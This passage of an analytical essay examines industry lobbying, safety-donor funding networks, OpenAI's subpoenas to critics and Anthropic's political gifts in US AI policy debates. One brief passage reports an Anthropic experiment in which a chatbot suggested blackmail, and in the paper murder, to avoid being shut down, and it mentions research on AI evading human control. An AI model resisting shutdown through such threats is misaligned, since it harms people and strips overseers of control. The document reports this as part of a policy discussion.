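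Some industry influence is useful. A voluntary safety policy may contain good ideas, and companies can explain a technology to lawmakers who might otherwise write bad laws about it. Wei and colleagues say that agenda-setting is not always harmful.

Control of information is harder to defend, because officials often cannot check what a developer tells them or find out what it has left out. Interviewees pointed out that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies choose which examples of responsible use to share. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Developers also have a legal reason to avoid writing down the dangers they find. The paper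 quotes a legal website's warning to companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit.

Companies influence academia through grants, jobs and access to computing power that universities cannot afford. They do not need to change anyone's opinion because, as the former staffer told Wei and colleagues, they can support academics who already agree with them, for instance by endowing a professorship or offering a seat on an advisory board. Those academics may be sincere, but officials will hear more from them than from equally qualified academics who disagree. Another interviewee recalled asking a circle of researchers at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had a connection with Google DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. An anecdote cannot show how common such ties are, and studies of academic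 funding give better evidence.

Interviewees in seven interviews mentioned both the media and the social status of technology executives. Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events, although two interviewees said some outlets are strongly hostile to the industry. Executives who oppose regulation sometimes dismiss outside experts as out of date, and some politicians like to be associated with a famous chief executive.

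*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 such methods and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. Two people classified each article independently. They chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles and settled the rest by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs, and their list is most useful as a description of possible methods.

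### Whether more rules would mean more capture

Lawmakers need technical knowledge, and the developers have most of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this is a reason not to regulate in haste. Lawmakers who know little about AI will ask the dominant companies for help, and those companies have their own interests. A rushed law could then appear to restrain these companies while protecting them from competitors.

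Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees were more worried about the opposite outcome, in which industry influence leads to weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One of them said that AI companies were not yet pursuing this, and another thought that legal barriers to new competitors hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues recommend that the government depend less on companies by hiring more technical staff and funding independent research. This is a reasonable response to the fear of capture, but it takes time, and a law passed before those experts are in place would still face the problem that *Law Proofing the Future* describes.

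Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured. They thought industry influence was already high, and many were concerned about it, but capture also requires a result that harms the public. They disagreed about what the public interest was, and named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation.

### "Deny and delay"

The claim that rules come late relies partly on history. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies paid for or promoted research that cast doubt on the dangers, then told the public the evidence was too weak to justify action, and regulation arrived long after it was needed.

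To show the resemblance, Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the topic removed and invite readers to guess where they came from. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965. Another is from Fred Singer, who argued against action on climate change in 1990. The third is from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California bill on AI safety. All three say that the evidence does not yet justify the proposed action.

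Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, since some people ask for more evidence because they want it. Casper and colleagues accept that those who call for "evidence-based" AI policy are a varied group, and they warn against judging them by isolated quotations. They make a more specific complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks, and the article did not mention these ties. Its publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but still did not name the affiliations. The omission does not prove the article wrong, but it meant that officials reading the article could not take those interests into account.

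The comparison with tobacco fails partly because doctors already had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking killed people, and the US Surgeon General had said so the year before. Nobody has similar records for the most extreme risks of AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of those risks are not based on past data. Casper and colleagues reply that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings. The example shows why the absence of a disaster doesn't prove safety, but it doesn't help identify which warnings about AI are correct.

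The other difference is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction risk, whereas tobacco executives spent decades denying that cigarettes caused disease. "Deny" therefore describes these developers poorly. "Delay" may still fit some of them, because a company can agree that AI is dangerous and still oppose each bill as premature or badly written. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Birhane and colleagues also list tobacco industry methods that do not depend on denying harm, including legal preemption, which is now the main subject of AI lobbying.

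Casper and colleagues offer a useful way to separate people who want evidence from people who want delay. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban. It is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Anyone who sincerely wants better evidence should therefore be willing to support measures such as these:

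- registration of the most capable models with the government
- prompt reports of serious incidents
- risk assessments by independent outsiders
- protection for employees who reveal violations

Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

Developers may object that the paperwork would be a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that it is far lighter than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do some of the most demanding items. Developers may also fear that the information would lead to stricter laws or lawsuits. The reply is that stricter laws would follow only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. These answers are convincing for registration,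 which takes little work. They are less convincing for independent risk assessments and for the item that would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. A company could want better evidence and still have honest doubts about those two items.

### Deterrence

Political money may also have an effect before anyone spends it. A lawmaker thinking of sponsoring an AI bill may see little reward in it and a risk that a wealthy group will spend millions of dollars on hostile advertising. If the lawmaker drops the idea, the group has no advertising spending to report. A fund with only $10 million to spend on advertising can still worry every lawmaker who might be a target. Election spending would therefore be a poor measure of the fund's influence.

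In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those it saw as hostile to America's technological future. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues reported that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. This account is second-hand and does not show whether any official changed a vote. Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important method of influence, but the interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future began.

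It is hard to tell whether the threat of industry spending silences politicians, because frightened politicians and uninterested ones both stay silent. A threat can also backfire, since a candidate may win attention and donations by campaigning against the people who made it, and a rival fund can defend the candidate. People who believe in deterrence can reply that these benefits go to politicians who have already decided to take a stand, while their argument mainly concerns lawmakers who never introduced a bill. The 2026 elections allow only a partial test, because they show what happened to candidates who spoke up.

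### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

A rich company can also use legal action to burden its critics. Answering a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, can take up much of a small organisation's time and money. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were all part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and later sued it over its change from a nonprofit into a business. The recipients called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation.

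Encode, an AI safety group that supported the California transparency law SB 53, received one of OpenAI's subpoenas. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another in his own name. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers while Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner, according to his account in the newsletter thezvi (*OpenAI #15*). OpenAI asked for any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications between Encode and either Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none.

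Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a small watchdog, says in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that OpenAI asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying that it had only submitted comments on how to align the law with other standards. OpenAI also claims that Musk has run a smear campaign against it through intermediaries and has coordinated with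 Zuckerberg.

This explanation is plausible in Encode's case. Musk owns a competing AI business and has paid for AI safety work, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments, so OpenAI could reasonably ask Encode about its links to him. The explanation fits the Midas Project less well. Johnston says his group has never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and has criticised Musk's own AI company even more harshly than OpenAI. Some of the congressional offices the group contacted might conceivably have had something to do with Musk's lawsuit, but answering a demand to know about all of them would also show OpenAI how one of its critics was lobbying.

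The subpoenas did not silence Calvin or Johnston, who both publicised them widely. But Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after news coverage of the dispute, and he suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation. A subpoena could have that effect even if the company had a legitimate reason for sending it.

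## The view that warnings about AI are a well-funded campaign

OpenAI's questions about who was behind Encode reflect a wider suspicion of safety groups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Jason Kwon of OpenAI and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, suggested that some of these groups acted in their own interest or that of hidden billionaires. The groups called this intimidation. But the accusation rests on a serious argument that a few donors have built a network with far more influence than one would expect from its budget.

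### What the critics claim

Marc Andreessen made an early version of the argument in a June 2023 essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He used economists' distinction between the Baptists, who supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was harmful, and the bootleggers, who made money from the ban. He argued that anyone who gets a salary or grant for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger. "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately," he wrote.

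In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calculated that funders from effective altruism, the movement for evidence-based giving, had put half a billion dollars since 2014 into work on AI as a threat to human existence. She called the result a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine". By November 2025 her total had passed $1 billion and her map of the field covered hundreds of groups, which she described as a "top down" movement. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks cited her research in a post about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and claimed that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI.

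Leading the Future gives the same reason for its existence. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, spoke of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment", according to Fortune (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warning of "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

Proponents of this view argue that AI companies spend most of their money on chips and buildings, while safety donors spend most of theirs on people who try to persuade. They also argue that the donors are few and think alike, so the groups they support push for the same things, and that the donors choose places where a small sum can have a large effect, such as a Senate office with no technical staff. If all this is right, total budgets are a poor measure of influence.

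### Fellows in Congress

The best-documented example is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, helped start in 2022. Horizon trains people with backgrounds mostly in AI and biotechnology and helps place them in Congress, federal departments and think tanks for one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found more than a dozen of Horizon's AI fellows at work. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, less than a third of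 what Microsoft reported for lobbying in 2025.

Unlike a lobbyist, who has to ask for a meeting, a fellow works in the office and may help to draft the bill. Tim Stretton of the watchdog POGO told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme has no policy agenda, that applicants' opinions about long-term AI risks do not affect selection, and that Horizon leaves the choice of office open. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Its own description of the fellowship from August 2022 only partly fits these accounts. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected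 no particular worldview.

Nobody has shown that a fellow changed a law. The Senate offices that answered Politico said the senators made their own decisions. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mainly on a law on computer chips and science funding. Congress has not passed Blumenthal's licensing plan.

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also support congressional AI fellows, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to a news report reposted on the forum belfry.rip. Zwetsloot said he hoped Congress would one day hire enough experts of its own to make such programmes unnecessary, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it.

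### Grants to think tanks

Open Philanthropy gave much larger sums to institutes that advise the government. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got $55 million before it opened in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, which made up nearly all its funding. RAND, an older and larger institute, got $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and CSET's first director, could decide how to spend both RAND grants.

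In April 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people in a philanthropic network. He said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members and that it was not a RAND report, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he made that request because the proposal was unfinished. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

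This is good evidence that experts at these institutes reach and influence lawmakers, but weaker evidence that the grants determined what the experts said. RAND says its strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis. CSET says it keeps "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. The Center for a New American Security, which has also received grants for work on AI, says it takes no institutional positions on policy.

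Such rules cannot exclude every kind of influence, because a donor can choose researchers whose conclusions it expects to like. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies choose academics this way, and the same standard should apply to philanthropists. Open Philanthropy responds that it supports many people in AI policy who do not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

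Some of the objections come from academics who want more regulation of AI. Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told Politico that the network was drawing lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would focus on AI only once. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic and present risks at the same time. Congress has passed no broad AI law on either kind of risk, so it is hard to tell whether one displaced the other.

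### Journalists, campaigners and video makers

The Tarbell Center, which receives money from Coefficient Giving, pays for reporting on AI and places journalists in newsrooms. Its grants average more than $7,600 an article and run as high as $20,000, according to *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* in The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the safety movement. The Dossier infers that the money buys frightening coverage. The size of the grants alone cannot show that, since an investigation may take weeks and an editor can still refuse to print the result. A fair test would compare the articles Tarbell paid for with others by the same reporters. It would also have to look at which subjects the reporters chose, because a reporter may pick a story that suits a funder without being told to.

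For about a decade, safety donors aimed mainly at universities, AI companies, think tanks and government. They have recently turned to the general public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The Future of Life Institute had paid for 30 media projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, supported a dozen or so video makers for eight weeks and required that 60% of their output in that time deal with AI's effects on society. Fellows could cover jobs as well as extinction, and one of them, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work.

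ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid for an episode of Hank Green's science channel that drew 1.8 million views. Green says he wants his audience to hear a range of opinions. He leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he describes himself as an optimist. ControlAI also wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and advised on a similar American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, according to a TIME article quoted in a hostile blog post, *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026). According to Ji, neither bill's sponsor mentioned ControlAI's part in their press material, although the British sponsor thanked the group in the House of Commons.

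The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in late 2022. The Dossier reports that some of the center's staff set up Humans First, a campaign group that called itself a nonpartisan social movement and later chose to concentrate on conservatives. This is a reason to doubt that Humans First began spontaneously, but it does not establish that Coefficient Giving paid for it or that its members are insincere.

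### How much of the money pays for persuasion

The largest known grants contradict the claim that safety money goes mostly to persuasion. The four that Coefficient Giving singled out in 2026 total more than $300 million, most of it for research. If its published figures for technical grants and for AI safety as a whole describe the same programme, technical research received 27% of the money in 2024 and 45% in 2025. The rest includes computer security and training, so not all of that is persuasion either. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure covers money to "study or mitigate" the risk, so it includes laboratory research as part of the campaign.

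Larger totals are even less useful. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* says effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have already spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. The first figure is almost six times Weiss-Blatt's total and probably includes much giving to other causes. Bull Moose Project is also not a neutral source. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that it shares an address and has financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which received $1 million from President Trump.

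Advocates do spend a larger share of their money on persuasion than AI companies do. The estimated budget of Americans for Responsible Innovation equals about 6% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025, while Meta's spending on federal lobbying equals about 0.02% of its spending on property and equipment. Comparing total budgets therefore exaggerates the advocates' disadvantage. But companies may still spend more on persuasion because their budgets are so much larger, and they have far more lobbyists.

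Research can also become material for campaigns. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research to help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control. He now thinks the field has plenty of research on that subject and needs people to explain it. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told creators about a video of his that had flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. In this case, the alarming finding came from an AI developer, and changing the title cost nothing.

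### A network, but how coordinated and how secret?

Groups can share a funder without being part of one plan. Some want work on superintelligence to stop immediately, while Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 for safety research. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the field is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest.

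Coefficient Giving's description of its work gives the critics some support, however. Coefficient Giving writes that part of its job is to help create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't. It also encourages the groups it supports to propose larger plans. A single funder therefore helps decide which organisations exist and how fast they grow, even if it never tells them what to say.

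Charitable funders publish much of what they give, which weakens the charge of secrecy. Weiss-Blatt took her totals from funders' websites and public databases of donations. The political side of the movement is less open. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Public First Action said in April 2026 that it had more than $50 million in cash, and its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million. At least $30 million must have come from donors it had not named. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to the network's political committee, told Transformer that this use of a nonprofit "seems pretty standard" (*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*).

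The industry's side also conceals its involvement. A marketing agency working for Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project linked Build American AI to two accounts on X, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. One account mocked people who fear AI, and the other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them and posted violent messages. If the link is right, some of the extreme rhetoric that industry figures blame on safety advocates came from an account linked to the industry's own campaign.

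### Warnings from people who need no grants

Andreessen's charge is weak against people who could earn more by staying quiet. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. In July 2026, employees of several rival developers jointly asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Soon afterwards, Robert O'Callahan gave up a job at Google working on faster AI chips.

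Andreessen concedes that some of the people warning about AI helped to build it. He suggests that they exaggerate its dangers to make their own work seem important. That may be true of some of them, but it concerns their vanity and doesn't support his claim about pay.

A better reply from critics is that safety donors spent years training people who later took jobs at AI companies, so an engineer who needs no grant today may still have first met these ideas on a course that a donor paid for. A count of the employees who speak out and came through such programmes would help to settle how common this is. Adelstein answers that none of this bears on whether the risk is real, since a claim does not become false because wealthy people believe it.

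### Amplified or created

The critics often conflate two claims. One is that donors amplified an existing concern by giving people who already held it salaries, staff and larger audiences. The other is that donors created the concern, and that hardly anybody would otherwise worry about AI destroying humanity. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, makes both claims in one sentence, writing that the debate "did not arise organically" and that a well-funded network "significantly shaped" it. Evidence that the network shaped the debate does not prove that donors created the concern.

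Warnings about AI predate the money now spent on promoting them. In a 1951 lecture, more than sixty years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. But an old idea can remain obscure until somebody pays to spread it, so its age does not explain why so many people now take it seriously.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that donors had created public distrust of AI. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is almost no evidence about the effect of donations. Comparing the United States with other rich countries where safety donors have spent little would be more informative. Sacks's claim also fits poorly with what people worry about. The Seismic Foundation, which itself works on AI safety,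 found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships. If a campaign about existential risk had created the distrust, people would probably fear that risk most.

There is better evidence that money amplifies the warnings. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while one collaboration it paid for drew 1.6 million. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) sees a similar effect, without any payment, in the film *The AI Doc*. She objects that the film presents Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading voice on extinction risk, alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as if their views were equally well supported.

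Attention to AI risk has also risen when spending could not have been the main cause. The FTX fund collapsed in November 2022, and fears of extinction became front-page news the following year, after the release of ChatGPT. In September 2026, Coxon's resignation post got more than 100 million views in a day. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters grew as much in about a week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

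Earlier advocacy may have affected how politicians reacted to that news. Representative Greg Casar already feared extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. When Soares went to Washington after Coxon's resignation to meet one member of Congress, about six came to ask him questions. They wanted an expert because of the news, and years of donations had helped make experts with Soares's views available.

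Researchers could test the two claims more directly by using the published grant records to compare what people wrote about AI before and after their first grant. They could also compare these recipients with scientists in the same field who never received a grant. If the recipients were already giving the same warnings, the grants mainly gave them time and an audience. The claim that donors created the concern would be much stronger, at least among the experts, if many of them took up the subject only after receiving money. Testing whether donors created concern among the public would require finding places where campaigns increased their spending while there was little news about AI.

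## The view that both sides are financed by the same industry

A third view is that much of the money on both sides comes from people who are getting rich from AI, whereas the accounts so far treat the AI industry and the safety movement as opponents. NDTV Profit describes Leading the Future and Public First as "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money", and Sledge counts their combined election spending as the work of one lobby.

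People who hold this view disagree about why the shared financing is a problem. David Sacks and other supporters of light regulation say that Anthropic funds advocacy for safety rules because the rules would hurt its competitors. Critics who want more regulation than either network supports say that a quarrel between two groups of technology donors leaves little room for unions, civil-rights groups and consumer groups.

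### Anthropic's gifts and the ban on election spending

Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action on 12 February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July. In the July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Anthropic's February announcement (2026) did not mention this condition, and Bloomberg described the gift as election money in its headline at the time, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A week later, Public First Action's Democratic arm spent $450,000 to support Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

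That spending may not have broken the condition, because Public First Action had other donors. The group said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so Anthropic's first gift was at most a quarter of the total. If the $80 million excluded the second gift, Anthropic had supplied less than 40% of the group's money by late July.

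The condition may still make little difference. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend it on advertisements about AI policy. If Anthropic gives $20 million for the same advertisements, the group can move its original money to elections. The condition would matter more if the group had planned to spend little on policy work. Outsiders would need Public First Action's internal budgets from before and after the gifts to know which case describes it.

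Anthropic's condition does not cover personal gifts from people who work there. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network, Sledge reports. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting Bores and three other candidates, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Both sums are small next to the $50 million that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and three others gave Leading the Future in 2025.

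A company's employees do not always support its leaders' donations. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly objected, according to NDTV Profit.

### Raising rivals' costs

On 14 October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. He was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had written in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI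 advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Economists call the strategy Sacks described "raising rivals' costs", after a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Suppose every AI developer had to spend $10 million a year on safety reports. For Anthropic, with annualised revenue of about $81 billion, that would be about 0.01% of revenue. A startup with revenue of $20 million would have to spend half of it, and investors might decide not to back the company. Anthropic would then face fewer competitors in a few years.

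Amodei (2025) replied a week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, would not work like this. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so the startup in the example would pay nothing. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also wrote that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that he would prefer one federal standard to differing state laws.

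This is a good answer to the charge about startups, but Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large competitors. It had published a safety policy long before SB 53, so a law requiring such policies adds little to its costs. A large developer with hardly any safety staff would have to hire some, which would raise its costs. That would not be regulatory capture if the public ended up safer.

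Sacks's theory fits export controls better than state transparency laws. Anthropic called for controls on AI chip exports in both of its gift announcements. These controls hold back Chinese developers and reduce Nvidia's sales, while Anthropic buys chips and doesn't sell them. Amodei defends the controls on national security grounds and says Anthropic has given up significant revenue by restricting its own sales to Chinese-controlled companies. The policy could be right and still help Anthropic commercially.

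Anthropic's response to SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, is harder for Sacks to explain, because a company trying to burden its competitors with rules should have welcomed it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large AI companies, says that Anthropic "waffled". Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed the drawbacks, though it was not certain.

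Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not tried to advance state laws. But California's legislators were working on SB 1047 before Anthropic supported any version of it, so the company did not start the states' interest in regulation.

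Developers can also have an honest commercial reason to want rules that bind them along with everyone else. A company that wants to test its models for longer may fear losing customers to a competitor that releases sooner, and a law that binds both removes that fear. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study a related case, in which one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules on the second company alone can make the product less safe. Suitable standards for both can make it safer and more capable than it would be without regulation, because they commit each company to doing its share. The two companies in the model depend on each other and do not compete, so the result only illustrates how a company might benefit from rules on itself.

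By July 2026 Anthropic was asking for more than transparency: it wanted governments to be able to check developers' safety claims, fine developers, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. A power to block releases would first affect the developers with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Asking for that power is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity than supporting SB 53, which required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic could still benefit if regulators adopted its testing methods as the standard. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a bill that would burden it more than its competitors.

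### Wealth that rises with AI

Anthropic's company gifts are much smaller than its founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each of the seven founders was worth about $3.7 billion. In March, Transformer put the combined pledge at $37.8 billion, using an estimate that each founder held 1.8% of the company. Bull Moose Project gives the same $37.8 billion figure for money "promised" by effective altruists and people connected with Anthropic, so its figure probably consists of this pledge, which is not specifically for AI safety.

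Transformer used a valuation of $380 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic's shares began trading, the pledge would be worth about $150 billion, roughly four times as much, assuming the founders' stakes have not been diluted or sold since March.

A hypothetical donor owns $2 billion of shares in AI companies and gives 5% of their value, or $100 million, to AI safety each year. The industry invests $400 billion a year, 4,000 times as much. If her shares triple to $6 billion, her 5% becomes $300 million. If the industry's investment has meanwhile grown to $600 billion, it is now 2,000 times her giving. The ratio has halved only because the industry did so well, and the gap in dollars has grown by almost $200 billion.

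The donor also has more to lose from regulation. A law that cut the value of AI shares by a tenth would have cost her $200 million before the rise and $600 million after it. Even if she doesn't care about her own wealth, the safety groups she supports would now lose $30 million a year under the law, compared with $10 million before. She might decide in good faith that her grants do more good than the law would.

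Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If donors gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. Much of it will go to causes such as global health, but even if all of it went to AI safety, it would be about a twentieth of the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

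Part of Ransohoff's total belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that one of the foundation's main areas is "AI resilience", which overlaps with his organisation's work. Neither article names a safety advocacy group that has received the foundation's money, so there is little basis yet for counting the foundation among the funders of warnings about AI.

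The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI shares fall, donors will have less to give to the groups that examine AI companies, possibly just when those groups are needed more. That depends on why the shares fall. A serious accident would strengthen the case for scrutiny, but a fall in demand for AI products might slow development and make scrutiny less urgent.

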